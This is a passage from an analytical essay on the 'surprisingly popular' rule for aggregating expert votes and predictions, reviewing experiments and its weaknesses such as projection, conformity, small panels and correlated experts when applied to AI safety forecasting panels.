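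Krueger and Clement tried to measure how much projection is excessive. In their first experiment, 122 students at Brown University said whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry", and later estimated how many adults would agree. For every statement, the students who agreed with it gave a higher average estimate than those who didn't. Across all the statements, the estimates averaged about 56% among students who agreed and 44% among those who didn't.

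Krueger and Clement compared the estimates with actual population figures to separate excess projection from reasonable projection. Students tended to err in the direction of their own answers, with an average correlation of 0.16 between answers and errors. Warning them about the bias, showing them the true figure after each estimate, or doing both didn't reduce this tendency. But projection also made the students more accurate, because without it their estimates would have had almost no relation to the true figures. Students with unusual opinions showed the most bias because they projected as much as students with typical ones.

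In a second experiment, 97 students saw whether one randomly chosen person agreed with a statement. When that person disagreed with them, the two answers should have cancelled out, since neither is better evidence about the public. But students who agreed with the statement estimated 59% support after seeing someone disagree, while students who disagreed estimated 47% after seeing someone agree. They gave their own answer more than twice as much weight as the stranger's. So telling panel members that colleagues disagree may not be enough to correct their predictions.

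The evidence is mixed. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), 73 people alternated between making choices and predicting someone else's, and there was no significant correlation between the preferences they showed and those they attributed to others. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) still lists as an open question whether the false-consensus effect is rational in the way that truth serums require.

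Hanswijk looked more directly at how people make their predictions. In the thesis experiment, 94 students and recent graduates judged whether five artworks were worth more than €30,000 and predicted how others would answer. They then predicted the answers again, once assuming that their own answer was right and once assuming that it was wrong. An ideal respondent's first prediction would be an average of these two, weighted by confidence. Roughly a third of respondents came closest to this. Another third seemed to consider only the case they thought more likely, and the rest predicted the same vote in both cases.

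These proportions are rough, because many people contradicted themselves. In 123 of 470 cases, a respondent gave the same figure for both worlds, but that figure differed from their first prediction. Asking people to state their confidence first made no clear difference. Still, the last third is a concern because the rule relies on respondents knowing how the vote would change if the other answer were true.

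### Misreading the whole group

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most of them privately think. People on both sides of a question can make the same mistake. Ross and colleagues observe, for example, that abusive and non-abusive parents might all underestimate how common child abuse is. Their speeding-fine story is a milder case, in which 54% of students would contest the fine, but even those students predicted on average that 52% would pay it. Contesting was surprisingly popular, at 15 points above the average prediction of all students, because the students misjudged one another. The gap is not evidence of whether contesting was wise.

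In the algebra above, pluralistic ignorance shifts *q*, which matters more than *d* because it affects everyone's prediction. Suppose 60 of a panel of 100 AI safety researchers privately expect a safety method to keep working on more capable models, and 40 do not. If the optimists write most of the papers and posts, the panel might predict that 75% will say yes, and the rule picks "no". If the pessimists write most of them, the panel might predict 45%, and the rule picks "yes". The researchers hold the same evidence in both cases, but the answer changes because the rule favours whichever side writes less.

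Sometimes the quieter side does know more, for example if its members work at companies that don't let them publish. But people also stay quiet because they have little to add. AI researchers have misjudged one another's views in surveys, so the problem does occur in this field. A gap between an answer's actual and predicted popularity would still be useful evidence that a panel misjudges its own opinion, but it wouldn't establish which opinion is right.

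### Voting with the crowd

Conformity affects the votes themselves, as in Keynes's newspaper competition. The Noisy Channel's *pluralistic ignorance and bayesian truth serum* (2010), a blog post about prediction markets, describes how people might set aside their own opinion and vote for the one they wrongly think the group holds.

The surprisingly popular rule can make this worse. In the panel with 60 optimists, 40 pessimists and a predicted yes vote of 75%, honest voting gives "no" 40%, which is 15 points more than predicted, so the rule selects "no". If 15 pessimists say yes to fit in, the yes vote rises to 75% and the gap disappears. If one more joins them, the rule selects "yes". The majority answer then passes a test designed to expose mistaken majorities, but only because 16 pessimists hid their views.

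Conformity can also look like projection. If people vote with the side they expect to win, yes voters will predict more yes votes than no voters do, as they would if they were projecting. Ross and colleagues accept that what students expected others to do may have influenced their decisions about wearing the sandwich board, although the students chose in private and wearing it had a real drawback.

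Anonymous voting reduces the pressure to conform, and Prelec's scoring rule is meant to remove any financial reason to do so. Neither helps when researchers sincerely adopt the opinion of a colleague they respect. Their votes are honest but rest on the same evidence as the colleague's, so their errors are correlated.

### When nobody has the missing evidence

A common error is a mistake the whole panel shares because no member has the evidence to correct it. One example is the earlier case of a safety test that no known model can defeat. The theoretical gap is zero because the panel's evidence would look the same whichever answer were true.

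A real panel will almost never produce a gap of exactly zero, though. With 100 independent respondents, chance typically moves a 60% vote by about 5 points in either direction, and projection or overly cautious predictions also move the average prediction. The rule will still select an answer, because it has no option for concluding that nobody knows.

The problem is worse when researchers share a false belief about their evidence. Suppose they all rely on a test to decide whether an AI model is safe. The model is dangerous but passes, and 90% vote "safe". Because they trust the test, they expect 90% to vote "safe" if the model is safe and only 20% if it is dangerous. If they start with even odds and otherwise reason perfectly, "safe" voters predict a 77% "safe" vote and "dangerous" voters predict 28%. The average prediction is 72%, so "safe" is surprisingly popular by 18 points. This gap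 is larger than the correct answer's in the Philadelphia model, and it comes entirely from the panel's misplaced trust in the test.

Deliberate deception could have a similar effect. Hanswijk imagines a lobbyist who can convince most people of the opposite of whatever is true. An answer then gets fewer votes when it is true than when it is false, which reverses the pattern the rule depends on. Ideal respondents would know about the lobbyist and discount the message, but real ones might not.

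### What an informed minority needs to know

The best defence of the rule is that it needs only a minority of the panel to see the mistake and know that the others miss it. In *Hive Mind*, a Scientific American article about the 2017 paper, Prelec says that minorities can be badly wrong, but that people with more knowledge "often know other people won't share their information".

Suppose 10 of the 100 researchers on a panel doubt a widely used safety test because they know about a flaw in it. The other 90 haven't heard of the flaw and predict that 5% of the panel will doubt the test. The ten predict 15%. The average prediction is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6%, but 10% actually doubt the test, so the rule selects the ten's answer. Their prediction doesn't have to be very accurate, because they are so few that any prediction below 55% would give the same result.

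The predictions of the other 90 matter much more. If they predict that 12% will doubt the test, the average prediction is at least 10.8%, even if the ten expect no support. That is above the actual 10%, so the rule rejects the ten's answer. The defence therefore works well for a flaw that most of the panel has never heard of. It works less well for well-known disputes, including many in AI safety, because the majority already knows that the dissenters exist and may overestimate their numbers.

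The defence also requires some people to know more than others. When Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on dermatologists, it did better than the alternatives, but not by a statistically significant margin. Scientific American suggests this was because the dermatologists were all experts, so their knowledge varied less. A panel of AI safety researchers might have the same problem.

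## Tests on questions whose answers became known

In the 2017 experiments, Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on seven panels with 220 members in total. The dermatologists were one of these panels. The questions had known answers, so the researchers could compare how often the rule and a majority vote were right.

| Questions | Panel | Members |
|---|---|---|
| 50 on US state capitals | MBA students at MIT | 51 |
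| The same 50 | Princeton students | 32 |
| The same 50 | Members of the MIT community | 33 |
| 80 on general knowledge | Paid online workers | 39 |
| 80 images of skin lesions | Dermatologists | 25 |
| Prices of 90 artworks | Art professionals | 20 |
| The same 90 | MIT graduate students with no art training | 20 |

The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than the majority did across 490 questions, counting each panel's questions separately. If the majority got 100 questions wrong, the rule would get about 79 wrong. On the questions where respondents also stated their confidence, the rule made 35.8% fewer errors than the majority and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

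Results varied widely by subject. Errors fell by 48% on the questions about state capitals, which suit the rule almost perfectly. Each question named a state's largest city and asked whether it was the capital, as in the Philadelphia example.

Errors fell by only 14% on the general knowledge questions. The online workers' average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of these questions, compared with 22% of the questions in the other studies. With predictions that close to 50%, the rule could rarely overturn the majority.

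The dermatologists had 10.5 years of experience on average and judged whether lesions were benign or malignant, which biopsies had already established. Twelve dermatologists saw 40 benign and 20 malignant lesions, and the other 13 saw 20 benign and 40 malignant ones, so half of the images had only 12 or 13 judges. The rule's lead on these images was not statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence against the rule, because such leads are hard to detect. Prelec and colleagues simulated 1,000 studies in which 30 respondents who reasoned perfectly answered 50 questions. The rule had a statistically significant lead over the majority in only 392 of them, and the majority never had one over the rule. In these simulations individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86% of the time, which left the rule few errors to correct.

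### Why the rule helped with art prices

The art panels put each work into one of four price ranges and predicted what share of their own group would value it above $30,000. The surprisingly popular rule lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%. If 35% of the professionals valued a painting above $30,000, it would be "cheap" by majority vote but usually "expensive" by the rule.

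Any method can identify more of the expensive paintings by calling more paintings expensive, so Prelec and colleagues tested whether the rule's lower threshold was in the right place. They estimated how the chance of an "expensive" verdict rose with a work's actual price. An unbiased method should call a work worth exactly $30,000 expensive half the time. The majority verdict was "expensive" much less often than that at this price, while the rule's rate was about half for both panels.

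The rule also distinguished expensive works from cheap ones about as well as the best individuals on each panel. This is more impressive for the students, since only 5 of the 20 showed a statistically detectable ability to tell the two apart, compared with 14 of the 20 professionals. An organiser with a record of past sales could have found a suitable threshold without asking for predictions. The rule derived its threshold from the panel's predictions, so its main attraction is for subjects that have no such record.

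### How the choice of questions affects the result

For the general knowledge quiz, Prelec and colleagues used pilot surveys to choose 80 questions so that the majority had been wrong on 39 and right on 39, with two ties. The capitals questions each named a state's largest city, which in most states isn't the capital. These choices suit a test of whether the rule can correct mistaken majorities, but they give it far more mistakes to correct than most surveys would.

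Suppose a method overturns 40% of wrong majorities and 20% of right ones. If the majority is wrong on 50 of 100 questions, the method corrects 20 answers and spoils 10. If the majority is wrong on only 20, it corrects 8 and spoils 16. The method improves accuracy only when the majority is wrong more than a third of the time.

The figures of 40% and 20% are invented, but any method that sometimes overturns correct majorities has a similar break-even point. The organiser of an AI safety panel won't know how often its majority is wrong, and so won't know whether the method would make the panel's answers more or less accurate.

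### Football, elections and basketball

Forecasting questions are a better guide to how well the rule might work in AI safety, because nobody can look up the answer when the panel votes. Sports and elections also supply hundreds of questions that researchers did not select for being misleading.

Lee, Danileiko and Vi applied the rule to all 256 regular-season games of the National Football League (NFL) in 2017–18. Each week 100 paid online participants picked the winner of every game and predicted how many others would agree. The main analysis used only those who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", between 12 and 33 people a week. The original paper reported 174 correct predictions. *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* lowered the figure to 170, or 66%, after another researcher found errors in the analysis. That was still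 better than 69 of the 94 media experts tracked in the study.

When the Seattle Seahawks played the Philadelphia Eagles, 42% of participants picked Seattle, more than the predicted 34%, so the rule chose Seattle, which won. When the Cleveland Browns played the Pittsburgh Steelers, only 22% picked Cleveland, but this was still more than the predicted 20%, so the rule chose Cleveland, which lost.

The corrigendum's text and its game-by-game counts rank the rule and a majority vote of the same participants differently because they treat tied votes differently. According to the text, the rule did slightly worse than the majority, but the counts give the rule 170 correct predictions and the majority 168. The counts treat the majority's nine ties as errors. The overall scores give half a point for each tie, as a coin toss would on average, which brings the majority to 172.5.

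Half points seem fairer, so the majority was probably ahead, but by only 2.5 games out of 256. The counts may also contain another error. The participants' majority and their confidence-weighted vote had different results in 81 games, while the participants' majority and the media experts' majority differed in only 46. This is odd because weighting a group's votes by confidence should change the winner only when the vote is close.

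In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) ran three more tests and published their plans before collecting the data. For football, 227 psychology students signed up to predict games in the 2018 NFL season. For elections, 309 online workers predicted races in the 2018 US midterms five days before the vote. For basketball, 111 people made predictions, most recruited through a sport psychology course and two Reddit forums, one for basketball fans and one for sports gamblers. Students and online workers also took a knowledge test so the researchers could analyze high scorers separately.

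| Panel | Events | Majority | Confidence-weighted vote | Surprisingly popular rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 216 | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| Football, high scorers on the test | 216 | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Elections, all workers | 110 | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Elections, self-declared experts | 110 | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| Elections, high scorers on the test | 110 | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
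| Basketball, everyone | 465 | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

The rule did worse than the average student when applied to all the football students, who were right 52.8% of the time on average. It was the most accurate method when applied to only the high scorers in football and elections, and when applied to the basketball participants, who knew far more about their sport than ordinary students did.

These leads are very small. The rule got 2.5 more football games right than the majority of the high scorers, 3.5 more elections and 6.5 more basketball games. Overall, it made 534 correct predictions out of 791 (67.5%), against 521.5 (65.9%) for the majority. The lead looks larger in betting terms. Rutchick and colleagues calculate that betting $100 on each event would have earned $2,300 more with the rule than with the next best method, but they describe their findings as "inconclusive".

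The basketball result also needs some caution. Rutchick and colleagues had planned to analyse experts separately in that study too, but too few experts made predictions each week, so they relied on the whole group. They accept that this makes the study partly exploratory.

The self-declared election experts did badly with every method, and worst with the rule. There were only 32 of them, and each predicted 25 of the 110 races, so a typical race had about seven predictions. Chance could easily explain part of the result. But the rule also works particularly poorly with people who overrate their own knowledge, because they may also overrate their knowledge of what others think. The NFL study also used self-declared experts and found no advantage over the majority. Testing people's knowledge is probably a better way to select experts for a panel than asking them to rate it themselves.

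FiveThirtyEight's published statistical forecasts beat the surprisingly popular method in all three of Rutchick's studies. They were right about 62.0% of the football games, 86.4% of the elections and 68.2% of the basketball games. Where past results or polls exist, a good model of them is a better choice than this kind of panel. Many questions about advanced AI have neither, so the comparison with a majority vote is more useful for those questions.

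### Putting things in order

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extended the rule to questions that ask people to rank several things. In the study, 720 online workers compared four countries by population, four films by box-office earnings or four paintings by auction price. Twenty people answered each of the 60 questions in each format.

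Four items have 24 possible orders, and few people could predict how many others would choose each. So the researchers asked some respondents only which order would be most common, then applied the rule to one pair at a time. If more people rank Russia above Kenya than the panel predicted, Russia goes above Kenya in the final ranking.

This requires turning a predicted order into a percentage. For example, someone who ranks Russia above Kenya and expects most others to agree might be counted as predicting that 65% will agree. Hosseini and colleagues chose the percentages that gave the best results on 15 of the questions, so their version needs some questions with known answers, which the original rule doesn't. A note on the results also gives averages over all 60 questions. These would include the 15 used for tuning, so they might make the method look a little better than it is.

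Even so, combining the votes and predictions gave much better rankings, although each was about as inaccurate as random guessing on its own. When respondents gave full rankings for both their votes and their predictions, the method recovered the whole order better than six standard voting rules for all three subjects, even though those rules used three times as many votes. It also beat them at finding the top item for countries and films, but not for paintings.

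The method also worked better when people voted for one top item and predicted a full ranking than when they voted with a full ranking and predicted only the top item. The two formats took about the same time to answer, so a survey with room for only one detailed question might do better to ask for a detailed prediction.

### Panels of language models

Researchers have also begun to apply the rule to panels of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, built 16 panels of four models each from eight older models, including GPT-4o. They compared the rule with a majority vote on three sets of questions:

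- On UltraFeedback, where the models choose the better of two written answers, the rule beat the majority for 15 of the 16 panels, usually by one to three percentage points.
- On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the rule lost for all 16 panels, by between 0.6 and 4.3 points.
- On data from ARMMAN, an Indian health charity, the models predicted whether a mother would listen to her next recorded health message. The rule won for 4 panels and lost for 12, twice by about 13 points.

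Ai and colleagues suggest that language models are more capable than human crowds and so share fewer of the biases that the rule exploits. A simpler explanation may be that the researchers did not ask the models for predictions, but estimated them from how often each pair of models agreed across all the questions. A person can see that the Philadelphia question will fool most people and predict a high yes vote on it. An average rate of agreement cannot reflect this, because it is the same for a trick question as for an easy one.

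Suppose four models choose between two answers, and none of them favours an answer because of its label. Predictions estimated in this way can then never reverse a three-to-one vote. The rule can only break two-against-two ties, and it always favours the pair of models that agree with each other less often. This can help, but if one model is close to guessing, the pair that includes it will usually agree less often, so the tie will go to the weaker side. That may be why both 13-point losses came from panels containing the smallest Llama model.

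In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), three language models marked student work and also predicted one another's marks. However, the researchers averaged the three sets of predictions and chose the mark with the highest average. This selects the mark the models most expect, whereas the surprisingly popular rule selects an answer that is more popular than predicted. The researchers call these results exploratory because the standard rule assumes a large panel. Neither experiment tests language models with the rule that Prelec and colleagues designed.

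### When some people know what the others miss

The rule did much better on state capitals than on football, probably because the two involve different kinds of knowledge. A person who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can also guess how someone who doesn't know will answer. A fan who picks an underdog rarely has a fact that settles who will win. Most followers of a sport see the same results and injury reports, and they disagree mainly about how to weigh them. A well-informed fan can also be wrong because the weaker team had a good day.

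Experiments with related methods support the idea that uneven knowledge matters. In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) had 459 online workers judge school science statements at five levels of difficulty. Each worker gave a probability that a statement was true and predicted the average probability others would give. The researchers gave more weight to workers whose own probability was further from the average they predicted, since these workers probably had evidence that others lacked. Someone who says 90% and expects an average of 60% gets six times the weight of someone who says 55% and expects 50%.

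This method scored about six points higher on a 100-point accuracy scale than a simple average, after the same adjustment moved both sets of combined forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. It beat all the alternatives at the four harder levels, but not at the easiest one, where nearly everyone knew the answers. The gains therefore appeared where some people knew things that others didn't. The method uses the same kind of information as the surprisingly popular rule, but this is not a test of the rule itself.

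The original rule doesn't always give the best-informed people the most influence. *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022) reports that a version using confidence as well as votes did this better and was more accurate on 500 problems. People who were right more often on similar questions had more influence on its answers. Comparing votes with predictions may therefore not be the best way to find a panel's hidden experts.

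The rule helps when some panel members have better evidence and the rest can still predict roughly how the group will vote. The dermatologists' result suggests that expertise alone isn't enough. The art students knew little, but the rule improved their verdicts because they recognised that most of their group would guess low.

Some questions in AI safety have this form, such as the earlier example of a safety test with a flaw that only a few researchers know about. Predicting when AI will outperform people at every task is more like predicting a football game, because researchers mostly have the same public evidence and disagree about what it implies. The experiments give some reason to expect the rule to help with the flawed test, but very little reason to expect it to help predict the date.

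## Small panels and correlated experts

The proof of the surprisingly popular rule assumes a very large panel whose members' evidence is independent given the true answer. AI safety panels are unlikely to meet either condition. For example, only a dozen people might be qualified to answer a question about a flaw in a safety test. Small size is the easier problem, because an organiser can estimate how much it reduces the rule's accuracy.

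### How often chance reverses the result

Let *x* be the share of the panel that votes yes. In the Philadelphia model, yes voters predict a yes vote of 6/7 and no voters predict 5/7, so the average prediction is

6*x*/7 + 5(1 − *x*)/7 = 5/7 + *x*/7.

The rule wrongly selects "yes" when *x* is greater than the prediction, which happens when 6*x*/7 is greater than 5/7, or *x* is greater than 5/6. If *x* is exactly 5/6, the vote equals the prediction and the rule gives no answer.

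In a very large panel *x* is 2/3, well below 5/6. In a panel of six, each member still has a 2/3 chance of voting yes, but *x* can reach 5/6 or more by chance. All six vote yes with probability (2/3)⁶, or 8.8%, which makes the rule wrong. Exactly five vote yes with probability 6 × (2/3)⁵ × 1/3, or 26.3%, which produces a tie. The table gives the same calculation for larger panels and compares the rule with a majority vote.

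| Members | Rule wrong | Rule tied | Majority right | Majority tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.8% | 26.3% | 10.0% | 21.9% |
| 12 | 5.4% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 11.1% |
| 25 | 4.6% | never | 4.2% | never |
| 100 | under 0.01% | never | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The gain from going from 12 members to 25 looks small because 25 people can't split exactly five to one. If a coin toss settles ties, the rule is wrong 22% of the time with 6 members, 12% with 12 and 4.6% with 25. Even with 6 members, the rule would do far better than a majority vote on this question, since the majority is usually wrong about it.

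A small panel can also benefit from the rule when the majority tends to be right. In the Columbia model, the average prediction is 1/4 + *x*/4, where *x* is the share of the panel voting "yes". The rule therefore correctly selects "yes" whenever more than a third of the panel votes for it, while a majority vote needs more than half. With 25 members, the majority is wrong by chance 4.2% of the time, but the "yes" vote falls below a third only about 0.04% of the time.

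These figures show the rule under favourable conditions, because they assume that everyone calculates their prediction perfectly and because both gaps are large. Random errors in the predictions matter less than chance variation in the vote. If each of 25 people misses by about 20 points in a random direction, their average misses by about 4 points, while chance typically moves the vote by 9.

Errors are much more likely when the gap between the actual and predicted vote is small. Suppose the correct answer would get 50% of the votes in a very large panel and respondents predict 45%. With a panel of 25, the answer would get less than its predicted share, and so be rejected, 35% of the time. With a panel of 100, this would happen 14% of the time, and the actual and predicted shares would tie another 5%. Reducing the chance of error to 2% takes about 400 members, and an organiser could recruit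 that many experts for few topics in AI safety.

### Simulated panels

An organiser doesn't know in advance whether a question will have a gap like Philadelphia's or a much smaller one. Prelec and colleagues therefore simulated a wide range of questions. For each one, they drew the prior and the two possible vote splits at random, chose which answer was true, and gave each ideal respondent a signal. They then compared panels of 6, 12, 33 and 1,000 respondents. The rule was almost never wrong with the largest panels, and with the smaller ones its performance was "good, though not perfect".

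The simulations discarded and replaced any question on which both signals would have led people to vote for the same answer. A plain vote on whether AI will cause human extinction could easily be such a question, so the simulated results apply to it only if the organiser sets a cutoff that divides the panel.

In the simulations, a majority of 90% was also right about 90% of the time, while a majority of 55% was little better than a coin toss. Larger panels would not have changed this. In the model, an answer with 90% of the votes is wrong only if it would have received more than 90% had it been true, which is rare among randomly drawn questions. A large majority is therefore some evidence of the truth if a question resembles a random draw, but much weaker evidence if it resembles the questions about state capitals, where a misleading clue leads almost everyone to the same answer.

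Small panels also make it hard to find out whether the rule works. The rule had a statistically significant advantage over voting in only 39% of the simulated studies with 30 respondents and 50 questions. By a standard approximation, a study would need about 140 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the same advantage. A trial on a few dozen AI questions could easily find no significant advantage even if the rule worked as well as the theory predicts.

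### What it means for experts to be independent

The rule assumes that experts' votes are independent once the true answer is fixed, so that one expert's vote doesn't help to predict another's. Experts can meet this condition and still agree often, just as two accurate thermometers in the same room give similar readings because they measure the same temperature. Two thermometers from a faulty batch can violate it because they may share the same error.

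The correlation *r* measures this dependence. It is 0 when the experts' votes are independent given the truth and 1 when they always vote alike. For example, two members of the Philadelphia panel vote the same way 56% of the time if they are independent and 64% of the time if *r* is 0.2, a difference an organiser would hardly notice.

Correlation reduces the benefit of adding more people. If each of *n* votes has variance *v*, which measures how much it varies by chance, and each pair of votes has correlation *r*, then the variance of the vote share is

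*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

With *m* independent voters it would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective panel size, the number of independent respondents whose combined vote would be equally reliable:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For 25 experts with a correlation of 0.2, this is 25/5.8, or 4.3. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it.

| Correlation | 25 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts | Upper limit |
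|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 11.4 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

An organiser who has 25 experts with a correlation of 0.2 gains almost nothing by recruiting another 975 like them. Whom the organiser adds matters much more. If 25 experts come from five laboratories, five from each, with a correlation of 0.8 between colleagues and none between laboratories, their effective size is about 6.0. Adding one more person from each laboratory leaves it at 6.0, to one decimal place, whereas adding five people from a sixth laboratory raises it to 7.1.

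The effective size describes how much the vote share varies, but the rule's chance of error also depends on where the correlation comes from. The correlation could come from copying, for example. If each of the 25 Philadelphia respondents has a 45% chance of repeating the verdict of one shared source, which is right as often as any individual, the correlation is about 0.2. When the source's verdict is yes, on average about 82% of the panel also answers yes, just short of the 83% at which the rule fails. If the predictions follow the same pattern as before, the rule's chance of error rises from 4.6% to about a third.

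### When one paper sways the panel

A stronger shared influence can make the rule fail no matter how many people vote. Suppose an influential paper argues that Philadelphia is the capital and persuades 60% of those who would otherwise have voted no, which raises the yes vote from 67% to 87%. If nobody takes the paper into account when predicting, and the people it persuaded now predict as other yes voters do, the average predicted yes vote is 84%. "Yes" is then surprisingly popular by 3 points, so the rule selects the wrong answer.

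A larger panel would make this mistake more likely. Chance might bring the yes vote below 5/6 with a few dozen respondents, but it almost never would with ten thousand. The rule fails in large panels whenever the paper persuades more than half of the potential no voters, since that takes the yes vote above 5/6.

The rule can still work if researchers account for a paper's influence when they predict one another's votes, and they usually know which papers have been influential. If everyone knows that the paper would persuade 60% of potential no voters whichever answer was true, they expect a yes vote of 98% if "yes" is true and 87% if it isn't. Their average prediction rises to 94%, well above the actual 87%, so the rule correctly selects "no" again.

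Respondents don't have to judge the paper's influence accurately. In this example, the rule recovers the correct answer if they believe the paper persuaded more than 18% of potential no voters, when it actually persuaded 60%. The requirement becomes stricter as the paper's influence grows. If it had persuaded 90% of potential no voters, respondents would have to believe it persuaded more than 77%.

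The reply only partly works. Even when everyone predicts the paper's effect perfectly, the gap shrinks from 14 points to 7, because the paper has made the two possible worlds look more alike. A panel of 25 would then be wrong 14% of the time instead of 4.6%. Experts also have to know about an influence to predict its effect. They may know that their colleagues have all read a famous paper but not that half of them learned the subject from the same teacher.

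Another difficulty is that people who find the paper convincing may think it persuaded their colleagues because it is right, and that it would have persuaded nobody if the answer were no. They would then expect only 67% to vote yes if the answer were no, which lowers their predictions of the yes vote. "No" still wins in the example, but by only 1 point, a margin that chance could easily reverse in any panel an organiser is likely to assemble.

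How serious this is for AI safety depends on whether its experts share influences they fail to notice. Opinion surveys cannot measure *r* directly, because *r* describes how votes vary together once the truth is fixed, and the truth is unknown for most of the important questions. The available evidence concerns whether experts' opinions cluster and whether their forecasts on questions that now have answers tended to miss in the same direction.

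### Camps of opinion

The clearest evidence of clusters comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The table shows the average ratings for six of the nine statements.

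| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
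| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Field describes two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that people can switch it off, and that others exaggerate the danger. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to reject all three claims and are more likely to work in safety. But the groups gave similar answers to the last two statements in the table, so someone's job helps predict their opinion on some questions but hardly at all on others.

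The safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, and all of their averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers had also taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge, so their agreement may reflect shared training or the way Field recruited them more than the opinions of safety researchers in general. But an organiser who recruits a real panel through personal contacts could easily end up with a similar group.

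Such a group would also have little disagreement for the surprisingly popular rule to use. If seven people average 1.29 on the statement about turning AIs off, at least five strongly disagreed and none agreed. A yes-or-no vote would be unanimous or nearly so. The rule can't overturn a unanimous vote, because an answer with 100% of the votes can't get less than its predicted share.

The safety researchers may agree with one another because they know more about the subject, so clustering doesn't prove that anyone is wrong. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. The people least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. An informed minority may see something the others miss, which is when the rule should help.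 Or people who already worry about AI may read more about the dangers. Neither the survey nor a vote with predictions can distinguish between these explanations.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a project by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 22 people in two groups. The "concerned" group, all experts in relevant subjects, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The "skeptical" group, mainly superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions), gave 0.12%. The organisers chose people because they disagreed about the danger, so the project doesn't show how common either opinion is.

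With camps this far apart, the result of a vote may depend mostly on who is invited. Suppose a panel of 22 votes on whether the chance of such a catastrophe is above 5%, and everyone votes as their camp would. If the panel has 14 concerned members and 8 sceptics, "yes" gets 64%. If the members expected an even split, "yes" is surprisingly popular by 14 points. With 8 concerned members and 14 sceptics, "no" would be surprisingly popular by the same margin. Neither result would be evidence about the risk, because the surprise comes only from members misjudging the make-up of the panel.

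### Disagreement within professions

Larger panels give some reason to doubt that experts think in blocs. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry for forecasts. *Introducing LEAP* compared these groups' forecasts on questions about AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

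Individuals disagreed much more. When asked how likely AI was to substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of the hardest problems in mathematics) by 2040, the most optimistic quarter of experts said at least 81% and the least optimistic quarter said 30% or less. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

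These results are evidence against the idea that a panel of economists would think differently from a panel of computer scientists. They don't rule out camps that cut across professions, like the two that Field describes. For instance, LEAP's 119 policy specialists come from a broad range of organisations, and the group's average would hide any split among them.

Wide disagreement also doesn't make errors independent. If three people guess 10, 20 and 30 and the answer is 90, they disagree, but all three guesses are far too low. An organiser who sees a wide spread of forecasts therefore can't assume that the errors will cancel out.

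### Forecasts that missed in the same direction

Many forecasts of AI progress have turned out to be too low. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Three of these were about benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, and one was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

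| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four surprises in the same direction are not independent failures, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have missed on all of them. The forecasters shared that mistake about AI, but they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They made a separate mistake in the opposite direction about climate technology, expecting green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture far more of it than they did.

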